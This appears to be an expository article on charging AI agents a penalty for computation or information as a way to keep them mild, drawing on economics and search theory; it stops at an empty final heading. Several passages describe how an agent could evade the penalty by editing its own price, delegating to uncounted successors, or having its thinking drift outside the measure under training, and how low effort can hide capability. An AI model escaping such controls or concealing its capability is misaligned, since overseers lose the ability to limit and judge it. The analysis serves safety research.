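# Can Charging an Agent for Its Own Thinking Keep Its Capability Low?

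## What it means to charge an agent for thinking

A thinking penalty is a term in an agent's objective that subtracts a cost for the information or computation the agent uses. An agent, in this sense, is any system that chooses actions so as to raise a score: a chess program, a delivery robot, a language model working through a list of errands. Most such systems earn their score from results alone. Under a thinking penalty the score has two parts:

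score = R − λC

R is the task reward. C is the amount of thinking, measured in a unit the designer chooses, and that choice of unit is the cost measure. λ (lambda) is the price, the score the agent loses per unit of thinking.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses an example small enough to work by hand. An agent must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a stock will go up. It earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Before answering, it may run computations, each of which subtracts λ from its score and produces one piece of unreliable evidence. Suppose the agent starts by treating every value of the underlying probability as equally likely. Guessing at once then earns 0 on average. One computation raises the chance of a right answer to two thirds, so the expected reward before subtracting λ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The agent therefore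 does better to run that computation if λ is 0.02, but to guess at once if λ is 0.5.

### Origins

Economists and computer scientists worked on this trade-off for decades, for reasons that had little to do with safety. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who can compute the best available option however complicated the problem. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, an approach now known as bounded rationality. In one of his examples, a person selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and judges each offer against it. Simon also estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but that a player who looks only for clearly won positions can examine fewer than 100.

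Simon mostly treated mental limits as fixed. The statistician I. J. Good defined a "type II" rationality that maximizes expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, pointed out in 1967 that strict theory obliges a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would end in paradox, but he could not prove it. There is also a practical version of this worry, because deciding how long to think is itself thinking. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this higher-level decision is often harder than the original problem.

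Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, got around the difficulty with approximations. They treated each step of a search as a decision, like a move in the game. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a set of notes on their later book, gives the rule: the value of a computation is how much it improves the chosen action, minus the loss caused by the time it takes. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the rule to language models that write out their reasoning. Their reward is how much the written reasoning raises the log probability of the correct answer, minus a constant γ times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used.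 The same reasoning appears in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer screens, where doing more computation is "not an objective in itself".

All of this work aimed to get better results from a given machine, and the charge it subtracted usually reflected real time spent computing. A designer who wants to restrain an agent may set the charge far higher than that time would justify. The agent then has something to gain by escaping the charge, unlike a chess program that is running out of time.

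### Mild optimization

The desire for restraint comes from a worry about agents that try too hard. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard example, in which someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink, and it paints one car pink and stops.

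An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to keep improving its plan. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. It therefore has a reason to keep adding spare cars, guards and inspections as long as they improve its chances at all. A thinking penalty can outweigh that improvement. Moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the expected score by 0.0009 points, so if the penalty for finding the better plan is 0.01 points, the agent keeps the plan it has.

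*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum essay that proposes penalties of this kind, starts from the fact that an agent's thinking is a physical process, a program running on a chip. The agent's objective can therefore refer to its thinking just as it can to anything else in the world. Comparing plans takes computation, so penalizing computation discourages the search for better plans. This would help most when the designer has described the goal slightly wrongly, because it takes a hard search to find the strange plans that exploit the error.

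Mild optimization differs from low impact, which means changing little in the world besides the goal. An agent told to minimize its side effects might still search very hard for ways to shrink them further. A bigger problem for a thinking penalty is that an agent can optimize mildly and still have a large impact. Arbital points out that an agent might find a plan that takes little effort but still fills the galaxies with pink cars. Charging for thought makes an agent safer only to the extent that drastic plans take a lot of thought to find, which depends on the task and on what the agent already knows.

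### Price and cap

A price on computation works like a taxi meter. The fare rises with the length of the ride, but a passenger who values the trip enough will still pay it. A cap works like an exam's time limit, which no candidate can pay to extend. An agent under a price maximizes R − λC, while an agent under a cap maximizes R alone with C held below some limit B. An agent can face both, like the one Callaway and colleagues study, which is charged λ for each computation and must answer after at most 29 of them.

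For one fixed task, a designer can often choose a price and a cap that lead to roughly the same amount of thinking, but their effects differ when the stakes change. If every reward is multiplied by 1,000 and the price λ stays the same, the agent behaves exactly as if the price had fallen to a thousandth of its old value, while a cap still limits it to the same amount of thinking. However, a cap doesn't discourage thinking below the limit, so an agent with nothing else to do will use its whole allowance for a trivial gain.

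Some rules that look like caps on thinking only charge for it. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe an agent that must say whether a number is prime or else pass. A correct answer earns 10 points and a pass earns 1, but the agent loses 10 points if its program runs for more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million. Halpern and Pass describe this as a hard deadline, and at these stakes it works as one, since a correct but late answer nets 0 and passing nets 1. If a correct answer earned 100 points instead, a late one would net 90, and the agent would do better to miss the deadline than to pass. A true cap requires a limit that holds however large the reward is, such as a processor that stops after a fixed number of steps.

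### Effort and capability

An agent's capability is what it could achieve if it tried, and its effort is how hard it chooses to try. A concert pianist playing a nursery rhyme with one finger can sound the same as a beginner who knows no other tune, and a listener could tell them apart only by asking for something harder. A thinking penalty acts directly on effort, and separate evidence is needed to show that it also affects capability.

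The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, capability control restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. Bostrom's capability controls include "stunting", which *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) describes as running the AI on inferior hardware or with inferior data. One participant in *Superintelligence 13 capability control methods*, an online reading-group discussion, reports Bostrom's warning that a designer would struggle to limit a system enough that it cannot improve itself out of control while keeping it useful.

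A thinking penalty does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its proponents hope for something like the result of stunting, a system that does not bring great intellectual power to bear, but the penalty works by giving the agent a motive to think less. The agent keeps its processors and knowledge, and leaves them idle because using them loses it points. A cap enforced by hardware does count as stunting. An observer who sees a penalized agent thinking less has therefore learned about its effort. To learn about its capability, the observer has to reduce the penalty or increase the reward for the task and see what the agent can then do. Neither measurement shows how long the agent will keep thinking less.

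### What the penalty counts

No instrument measures "thinking" as such, so a designer has to pick something countable to stand in for it. Each candidate leaves something out.

| Cost measure | What it counts | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Bits learned | How far observations change the agent's beliefs or choices | The work of drawing conclusions from facts the agent already has |
| Operations | Steps of arithmetic or logic on a particular machine | Steps on any other machine, and work that went into building or training the agent |
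| Tokens | Text that a language model writes out | Computation inside the model, of which a larger model does more per token |
| Physical time | Seconds between question and answer | Parallel work: a thousand processors can all run during the same second |
| Energy | Joules that the hardware draws | The extra thinking that more efficient hardware gets out of each joule |

Two quantities from information theory make "bits learned" exact. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow and that a forecast is right three times in four, whichever way it goes. A forecast of rain shifts the probabilities of rain and dry from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4). The KL divergence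 of the new belief from the old is

3/4 × log₂(3/4 ÷ 1/2) + 1/4 × log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/2) ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits.

A forecast of dry weather shifts belief equally far the other way, so the average shift is also 0.19 bits (0.13 nats, using natural logarithms). This average is the mutual information between forecast and weather. It would be 1 bit for a perfect forecast and 0 for a useless one. KL divergence can also compare behaviour with a habit. If a driver normally takes each of two roads half the time, but today takes the left one with probability 3/4, today's behaviour differs from habit by the same 0.19 bits. A penalty can apply to either kind of shift.

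Such measures leave out computation, as Halpern and Pass show with an example. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. Somebody offers to sell the first 20 digits. These carry no information about the secret number, but they cut the search from 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, to about a million. An agent charged only for information about the secret number could try every combination without being charged.

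A charge for computation can justify what *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) calls a "quick-and-dirty" method, one that is typically right and gives up when the answer does not come soon. But the paper acknowledges a hidden assumption that the agent knows in advance how much computation each program will need on each input. An agent with poor estimates may think far more or far less than the charge justifies. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* says that a real penalty would probably fall on carrying out a plan as well as on choosing it, since engineers cannot easily separate the two. For example, when the screen-operating agents of *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* call a software tool, a single call may both fetch information and press the buttons. Such a penalty favours plans that take little computation to carry out, which may or may not be the mild ones.

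### Two tests of stability

A penalty that works on the first day may not work on the hundredth, and it can fail in two quite different ways.

One test is whether the penalty still works when the agent can change or avoid it. An agent that can rewrite its program could set λ to zero. An agent that can build or hire others could delegate, leaving the thinking to a tool, helper or successor that the penalty does not count. Arbital distinguishes a reflectively consistent agent, which approves of its own design but may approve of others too, from a reflectively stable one, which would reject replacing its design with a different one. Only the reflectively stable agent passes this test. Arbital also says that building a second AI to optimize hard must not count as mild, even if building it took little effort. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* notes why this is difficult to write into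 a penalty: the penalty would have to count the thinking of the agent's successors without also counting all the thinking that humans do from then on.

The other test is outside pressure, above all from training that rewards results. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a system to raise its training score. If results count for a lot and the cost measure has gaps, the adjustments can favour versions of the system that do their thinking where the measure misses it. The system needs no plan or preference for this to happen, just as bacteria need no plan to become resistant to an antibiotic. A program that cannot edit itself or call for help passes the first test trivially but is still fully exposed to this pressure. An agent might also prefer to keep the charge on its thinking and still lose it when a developer retrains it on results alone.

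## Economic theory: how a price on information changes choices

The simplest agent to analyse is one that doesn't change its price and has nobody to delegate to. Economists have studied such agents since the late 1990s in the theory of rational inattention, which covers agents who choose how much to learn when information is costly. Christopher Sims began this work because people react slowly to economic news that they could read for free. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) models a person as a communication channel that can carry only a limited number of bits. In one example, a person would like to spend half their wealth this year and half next year, but knows only roughly how much they have. The less capacity the person has, the more they save on average, as a precaution.

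Sims's cap on capacity implies a price. With slightly more capacity, the person could choose slightly better, and economists call that gain per unit of capacity the shadow price. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) starts from the price instead. Its agent can acquire as much information as it likes at λ per unit, and it maximizes its expected payoff minus the total information cost, which is λ times the mutual information between the true state of the world and the agent's action.

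### The choice rule

The agent may learn about anything, as precisely or as vaguely as it wants. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy always produces the same pattern of choices:

P(a|s) = P(a)e^{u(a,s)/λ} / Σ_b P(b)e^{u(b,s)/λ}

Here s is the true state of the world and a is an action. P(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when the state is s, and u(a,s) is the payoff it then receives. P(a) is the average probability of action a over all states. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ is the price per nat (about 1.44 bits).

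The rule comes from balancing payoff against the charge for information. Taking action a in state s adds λ ln[P(a|s)/P(a)] to that charge. This term is zero for an action that the agent takes equally often in every state, and larger for one that it reserves for particular states, because the agent has to recognize those states. At the best strategy, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so u(a,s) − λ ln[P(a|s)/P(a)] must be the same for every action it uses in state s. Solving for P(a|s) gives the rule.

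The agent acts on a noisy signal of s, and the rule describes the resulting mixture of choices. When λ is close to zero, the exponentials magnify small differences in payoff, so the agent almost always takes the best action. When λ is very large, the exponentials are all close to 1, so the agent ignores the state and acts on its prior beliefs. The agent also chooses P(a), which depends on those beliefs and on λ. If a designer fixed P(a) in advance as a default, the same charge would become a KL penalty on the agent's policy.

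Matějka and McKay justify charging for mutual information by imagining an agent that learns by asking yes-or-no questions and pays a fixed fee for each. The mutual information is then proportional to the average number of questions the agent must ask. The agent never pays to distinguish two signals that would lead it to the same action, because merging them saves money.

A price on information also changes which options the agent considers, and it can make the agent choose the safe option less often. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveller chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train is worth 1/2 for certain. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the buses' speeds are independent, a fully informed traveller takes the train only when both buses are slow, which is 25% of the time. At a price of 0.4 per nat, the choice rule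 implies that the traveller takes the train only about 15% of the time, because it spends more of its attention comparing the buses than checking whether either beats the train. If the buses' speeds are negatively correlated strongly enough, the traveller ignores the train altogether, even when both buses might be slow.

### One question with two answers

The rule becomes easy to use when there are two equally likely states and the agent earns R for guessing the state correctly and nothing otherwise. By symmetry P(a) is 1/2 for each guess, so it cancels, and the probability of a correct guess is

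accuracy = e^{R/λ} / (1 + e^{R/λ}).

When R equals λ, the agent acquires 0.16 bits of information and its accuracy is 0.731. When R is 3λ, it acquires 0.72 bits and its accuracy rises to 0.953. When R is 10λ, it acquires 0.999 bits, nearly the full bit needed to settle the question, and its accuracy rises to 0.99995.

An agent that starts with a strong opinion may buy no information at all. Suppose it believes one state has probability p, where p is more than 1/2. If p is below the threshold e^{R/λ}/(1 + e^{R/λ}), the agent learns just enough to raise its confidence in whichever state it guesses to exactly that threshold. If p is above the threshold, the agent learns nothing and always guesses the likelier state. When R equals λ, for example, the threshold is 0.731, so an agent that is 80% sure learns nothing and is right 80% of the time. A price on information therefore never pushes accuracy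 below what the agent can achieve with what it already knows.

A confident agent in this no-learning zone gathers no information, but the protection is limited because the zone shrinks quickly as stakes rise. The agent starts to learn once R/λ, the ratio of reward to price, exceeds ln(p/(1 − p)). That threshold is 4.6 for an agent that is 99% sure, 6.9 for one that is 99.9% sure, and about 14 for one with only a one-in-a-million doubt. Inside the zone the agent doesn't check its opinion, so if the opinion is wrong, the price makes it act on the error.

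Adding a high-stakes option can also push an agent out of the zone. Suppose a safe action yields 1/2 in both states, while a risky one yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If state 1 has probability 0.8 and the price is 0.5 per nat, the agent learns nothing and always plays safe. Matějka and McKay add a third action, which yields Y in state 1 and loses Y in state 2. If Y is large, say 10, the agent has a strong reason to find out which state it is in. It then takes the risky action, which it never used before, whenever state 2 occurs, about 20% of the time.

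### Higher stakes undo a price

All of these formulas depend on R and λ only through the ratio R/λ, so raising the reward R has the same effect as lowering the price λ. Raising the reward has this effect under any thinking penalty. Matějka and McKay write that when the stakes rise, the agent behaves "just as he would if the cost of information had fallen". If a designer sets λ at 1, expecting rewards of about 1, the agent will be right about 73% of the time. On a later question worth 10, the same agent will be right 99.995% of the time, with no change to its program.

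To hold accuracy at 0.731, the designer would have to raise λ in proportion to every reward the agent might encounter. That requires knowing the rewards in advance, including those that follow from actions the designer didn't think of.

Unlike a price, a cap on information limits accuracy however large the reward is. If the agent in the two-state example can take in at most 0.16 bits, no strategy gets its accuracy above 0.731, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000,000. Raising the reward R doesn't help because the cap's shadow price rises in exact proportion, so R divided by the shadow price stays at 1.

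However, the cap has to apply to each question separately, because a shared cap limits the total an agent learns but leaves it most capable where the stakes are highest. Sims describes capacity as a single pool that a person divides among everything they are uncertain about. Suppose an agent faces ten such questions with a shared cap of 1.6 bits. If the questions matter equally, it uses 0.16 bits on each and gets about 73% of them right. If one is worth a thousand times as much as the others, it uses nearly a full bit on that one and answers it almost perfectly.

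### Costs that put certainty out of reach

Accuracy rises so fast under mutual information because this measure puts a low cost on certainty. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) illustrate this in *The Cost of Information* with a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Seeing one flip costs 0.19λ. Seeing infinitely many flips, which settles which coin it is, costs 0.69λ, only about 3.6 times as much. This seems strange compared with paying for laboratory tests or surveys, where the hundredth interview costs about as much as the first.

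Sims had already warned against using bits in such cases. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these supplies exactly one bit, even though the trial costs far more than stepping outside. Pomatto and colleagues say that mutual information reasonably measures the effort of absorbing a newspaper, but not what the newspaper spends on finding out the news.

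Their alternative requires that more informative experiments cost more, that two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs, and that an experiment that works only half the time cost half as much. With a technical continuity condition, these requirements leave only one family of costs, the log-likelihood-ratio cost. For every ordered pair of states i and j, it adds a coefficient β_ij times the KL divergence between the distribution of signals in state i and the distribution in state j. A large coefficient means that the pair is hard to tell apart.

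In the two-state example, if the coefficients are the same in both directions, a guess with accuracy q costs

k(2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)),

where k is the sum of the two coefficients and plays the role of the price. As q approaches 1 the logarithm grows without limit, so no finite reward buys certainty. Setting the marginal reward equal to the marginal cost gives

R/k = 2 ln(q/(1 − q)) + (2q − 1)/(q(1 − q)).

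When errors are rare, the last term dominates and is roughly 1 divided by the error rate, so the error rate is about k/R. With a mutual information cost, the error rate is about e^{−R/λ}, which falls much faster as R grows.

| Reward ÷ price | Error rate, mutual information | Error rate, log-likelihood-ratio cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 13% |
| 100 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 1.1% |
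| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.10% |

The two prices are in different units, so error rates can be compared between rows but not within a row. Raising the stakes from 10 to 100 times the price cuts the error rate by a factor of about 12 under the log-likelihood-ratio cost and about 10³⁹ under mutual information. If a designer has to use a price, its effect would therefore weaken much more slowly under the log-likelihood-ratio cost as the stakes rise. It would still weaken, because the error rate depends only on the ratio of stakes to price, R/k.

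The coefficients can also reflect what the agent is trying to learn. Pomatto and colleagues consider a country whose GDP per person could be any whole number from 20,000 to 80,000. They compare the cost of finding out whether it exceeds 50,000 with the cost of finding out whether it is even. Under mutual information, with every number equally likely, answering either question to a given accuracy costs the same. If the coefficients instead fall with the square of the distance between two numbers, so that closer numbers are harder to distinguish, finding out whether the number is even costs several thousand times more. That matches how hard it would be to measure GDP per person to the nearest dollar. However, this approach takes the designer a lot of work, because every pair of states needs a coefficient.

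### Lowering the bill by learning in stages

A designer can set a price for information, but the agent decides how to buy it. Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, distinguish between direct and indirect costs. The direct cost is what the agent pays for each piece of information it buys. The indirect cost is the least it can pay on average for the same final knowledge when it buys in stages and uses early results to choose what to buy next. The agent's behaviour depends on the indirect cost, so if buying in stages lowers the cost, the agent faces a lower effective price than the designer set.

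The log-likelihood-ratio cost has this weakness, as the two-state example shows. Let k be 1, and suppose the agent wants to go from even odds to being 99% sure. Buying that accuracy in one purchase costs 4.50. The agent can instead pay 0.34 for a weak signal that leaves it 70% sure of one state, then 1.29 for a test that either raises its confidence to 99% or returns it to even odds. If it returns to even odds, it starts again. Each round succeeds with probability 0.41, so on average the agent needs about two and a half rounds and pays 4.00, which is 11% less than the single purchase for the same accuracy.

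The saving is possible because the tariff doesn't depend on what the agent believes. An agent that is already 70% sure pays the same for a given test as one that has no idea, so it can choose tests that are good value given its current beliefs. Bloedel and Zhong prove that, under mild technical conditions, every cost that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs allows savings like this.

Under a mutual-information cost, an agent saves nothing by buying information in stages. Being 99% sure costs 0.637λ in one purchase, and the routine of weak signals and repeated tests costs the same on average. The cost depends only on where the agent's beliefs start and where they end up. Economists call costs of this type uniformly posterior separable, and staging doesn't lower any of them. They include the "neighbourhood" costs proposed by the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, in which states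 in the same group are harder to tell apart.

Bloedel and Zhong add another member, Total Information. It resembles the log-likelihood-ratio cost but weights each term by the agent's current probability for the corresponding state. At even odds it assigns exactly the costs behind the table's right-hand column, so certainty still has an infinite cost, but the agent can't reduce its total cost by learning in stages. The 2025 version of *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* adds that economists can often calculate the indirect cost from the direct one. A designer could therefore work out the agent's real price before using a tariff.

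The discussion so far concerns an agent that wants to reach a fixed level of knowledge. An agent with a fixed average budget can gain much more from buying information in stages. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows this with an example about labels, the judgements that developers buy to tell a machine-learning system what its training data contain. The agent must decide between two equally likely states, and each label names the right one with probability 0.75. If the agent buys exactly twenty labels and follows the majority, it is wrong 0.9% of the time. If it can instead decide after each label whether to continue, as long as it buys twenty on average, its best plan is to stop when one answer leads by about ten labels. A lead of ten makes that answer 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as the other, and the error rate drops to 0.0017%.

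The agent in this example improves by moving labels from easy cases to hard ones, although the labels themselves are no better than before. When the early labels agree, it stops well short of twenty and uses the remaining labels on runs where the evidence stays mixed. A limit on average use therefore restrains an agent much less than a limit of the same size on every run. With a limit of twenty labels per run, the agent could still stop early, but it could not use the leftover labels on a harder case.

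### Facts cost something and deductions cost nothing

All the costs described so far charge for facts about the world but not for computation, which is the gap Halpern and Pass illustrated with their safe. Suppose an agent knows that a number is 8,633. Its only prime factors are 89 and 97, so the theory treats the agent as already certain of them. Finding them yields zero bits and so costs nothing. The same would be true of a thousand-digit number, even though a computer might take longer to factor it than anyone could wait.

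If the agent doesn't know the number in advance, it is charged for reading it but still not for factoring it. Suppose the number is one of a million equally likely products of two primes. Copying it out requires about 20 bits of mutual information. Writing down its factors also requires about 20 bits, because the number and its factors determine each other. Angeletos and Sastry (2019), in *Inattentive Economies*, state the general property that any reversible transformation of the relevant information leaves the attention cost unchanged. They use it to show that competitive markets can make efficient use of people's limited attention. For someone who wants to limit thinking, the same property is a serious weakness, because much difficult thinking consists of turning information from one form into an equivalent one.

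The log-likelihood-ratio cost and Total Information have the same flaw. They penalize an agent for distinguishing between possible states, so an agent that already knows the state incurs no penalty. A chess-playing agent can see the whole board, so under any of these measures it could search a billion continuations without penalty.

Matějka and McKay's model also doesn't charge the agent for planning. The agent updates its beliefs perfectly, picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and works out which questions are worth asking, but is charged only for the answers. Working out which questions to ask can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian noted the same difficulty with deciding how long to think.

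Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent already knows, so it doesn't let a designer treat a number's factors as uncertain until the agent has computed them. Charging for deduction requires measuring something else, such as computing steps. An information price can still help if the danger is what the agent might find out, for example by watching its operators, but it offers little protection if the agent already has the facts and only needs to think about them.

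### Tests on people

Economists can infer from people's mistakes how much effort attention takes, even though people can't measure it themselves. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students a screen with 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their choices suited the number of red ones. The students had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. Those who finished early had to wait in the room until everyone else was done, so they gained little by hurrying.

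One of the four experiments varied the reward. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and 52 students each answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels. Each point they earned raised their chance of winning $40 by one percentage point. Average accuracy was 67% when a correct answer was worth 5 points and 75% when it was worth 95. The increase is evidence against a fixed cap on human attention, which would have prevented people from learning more when the reward went up.

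The rise in accuracy was also far smaller than a constant price on mutual information predicts. If the price is calculated from the students' 67% accuracy at 5 points, the formula predicts roughly one error in 700,000 at 95 points, but the students made one in four. Averaging can exaggerate the gap, because some students were nearly perfect at every reward and others were close to guessing throughout, but the pattern also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons between pairs of reward levels for the same student. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 of them and faster in 8.

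The broader theory, that people weigh rewards against some cost of attention, did better. Dean and Neligh found no significant conflict with it for 81% of the students. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) had reported a similar result in simple choices, using a test that assumes no particular cost. Caplin and Dean's *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* also found that people respond less to incentives than a cost based on mutual information implies.

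Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments tested the prediction that a new high-stakes option can make an old option more popular. In one version, students chose between a sure 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other. A second version added an option worth 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. Every student did both versions, in random order. In the state that favoured the gamble, students chose it 28% of the time without the extra option and 56% of the time with it. If students had learned the same amount in both versions, the extra option could only have drawn choices away from the gamble. The experiment had only 28 students, but the difference was statistically significant.

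The evidence for the no-learning zone is weaker. Dean and Neligh told 54 students in advance how likely each state was, and varied that probability from 50% to 85%. They used each student's accuracy at even odds to predict when that student would stop looking at the screen and always choose the likelier answer. Among students predicted to stop, between 27% and 35% did so, depending on the probability. Among those predicted to keep looking, between 0% and 13% stopped. Students were therefore more likely to stop when the theory predicted it, but most of those predicted to stop seem to have kept looking.

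Mutual information failed most clearly in an experiment with many possible numbers of red balls. The 23 students only had to say which side of a threshold the number was on, so 51 red balls and 60 red balls called for the same answer and earned the same reward. Under mutual information, the students should have been equally accurate in both cases. Instead, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional ball of distance from the threshold. The log-likelihood-ratio cost predicts this pattern when nearby numbers are harder to distinguish. Dean and Neligh got their best fit by combining Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhoods with a more flexible response to rewards. They kept this conclusion in the version published in 2023.

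There is little reason to expect artificial agents to respond to rewards as slowly as the students did, though that would help a designer. Nobody chose the students' attention cost, whereas a designer who charges an agent λ per nat has chosen the formula, and an agent that optimizes well will follow it. The experiments are more useful as a warning about measurement. A very small number of students did count the balls, and all the others could have. The average accuracy of 75% therefore measures how much counting the students thought was worthwhile, and it would badly underestimate how well they can count.

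## Search theory: how a price on computation sets a stopping point

An agent that already has every fact it needs may still have to search for a good plan. A price on computation, unlike a price on information, shortens that search. Megan Kinniment argues in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* that a price on computation can make a maximizer act like a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold.

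Kinniment's model is a ticket machine. Each time a player pays, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, where all values are equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. For an AI agent, each ticket is a plan, the number is how well the plan would do the task, and the ticket price, c, is the charge for examining one plan.

### The stopping rule

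Suppose the best plan so far is worth b. A new plan beats it with probability 1 − b, and when it does, it is better by (1 − b)/2 on average. Examining one more plan therefore gains the agent (1 − b)²/2 on average. The agent should stop when that gain is smaller than c, which happens when

b > 1 − √(2c).

Looking one step ahead is enough. Because b never falls, the gain from examining another plan never grows, so if the next plan isn't worth examining now, no later plan will be.

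At c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8, and one plan in five meets it. On average, the agent examines 5 plans, is charged 0.1 for the search, and ends up with a plan worth 0.9. At c = 0.0002 the threshold is 0.98, and the agent examines 50 plans on average. If c is above 0.5, even the first plan isn't worth examining. As with information, only the ratio of stakes to price matters.

The agent takes the first plan above the threshold, so at c = 0.02 it is equally likely to choose any plan in the top fifth. Suppose the top one-millionth of plans score so highly only because of an error in the designer's description of the goal. An agent that examined every plan would be certain to choose one of these, while the charged agent has a 5 in a million chance of doing so. Its behaviour resembles quantilization, a design in which the agent deliberately picks at random from the top fraction of its options.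 A commenter on *Laziness in AI*, a forum post that proposes penalties for hard work, points out that such small risks add up. At 5 in a million per search, an agent that runs 100,000 searches has a 39% chance of choosing at least one flawed plan.

The price also limits only the average length of a search. At a threshold of 0.8, about 1% of searches run past 20 plans. About one in 70,000 runs past 50, when the agent has already spent more than any plan could be worth. It continues because it can't recover what it has spent. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that, in general, the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain by learning the true worth of every option) divided by the price. For the ticket agent, that limit is 1/0.02, or 50 plans. The paper also shows that a single run can go on much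 longer, even when the agent follows the best possible policy.

### When a few plans are worth far more than the rest

These results depend on payoffs that stop at 1. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, gives the rule for other payoffs. If X is the value of a new plan, the threshold b solves

E[max(X − b, 0)] = c.

The left-hand side is the average amount by which a new plan improves on b, counting zero when it doesn't.

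The threshold depends heavily on how the payoffs are distributed. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, high values become rare quickly but have no upper limit, and the threshold is ln(1/c). Under a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth, a few values are far larger than the rest. If the minimum is 1 and the index is 1.5, a plan is worth more than x with probability x^(−1.5). The average improvement on b is then 2/√b, so the threshold is 4/c².

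| Plan values | Threshold at c = 0.02 | Average search | Threshold at c = 0.0002 | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 5 plans | 0.98 | 50 plans |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.9 | 50 plans | 8.5 | 5,000 plans |
| Pareto, minimum 1, index 1.5 | 10,000 | 1 million plans | 100 million | 1 trillion plans |

In the Pareto case the average plan is worth 3, but at c = 0.02 the agent rejects every plan worth less than 10,000. On average, it spends 20,000 points searching and finds a plan worth 30,000. The agent and the price are the same as in the uniform case, where it stopped after about five plans, so its low effort there did not indicate its capability.

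The Pareto distribution in this example has infinite variance, and the usual proof that the threshold rule is best requires finite variance. *House-Hunting Without Second Moments* (Ferguson and Klass, 2010) covers the case of infinite variance. Some stopping rules then have no well-defined average payoff, so the paper compares rules by their long-run average payoff over repeated searches. By that standard, no rule beats the threshold rule as long as the average value of a plan is finite. If the Pareto index is 1 or less, the average value is infinite, and no finite price makes the agent stop.

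A designer could respond by raising the price. To hold the Pareto agent to five plans on average, c would have to be about 1.17, nearly 60 times higher, and the designer would need to know the shape of the tail to calculate it. Limiting the payoffs is more reliable. If no plan can score more than 10, the threshold at c = 0.02 falls to 9.4 and the average search falls to 29 plans. A task such as painting one car pink has a natural ceiling, but a goal such as profit has none, and its rare huge payoffs may come from the drastic plans the designer wants to avoid.

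A charge per bit would restrain the Pareto agent even less than a charge per plan. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) models deliberation as drawing options at random until one hits a target. The cost must depend continuously on the probability of a hit, rise as hits become rarer, and add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions, so the cost grows with the logarithm of the average number of draws. If the average search grows from five plans to a million, an agent charged per plan pays 200,000 times as much, while an agent charged per bit pays for 19.9 bits instead of 2.3.

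### Choosing which plans to examine

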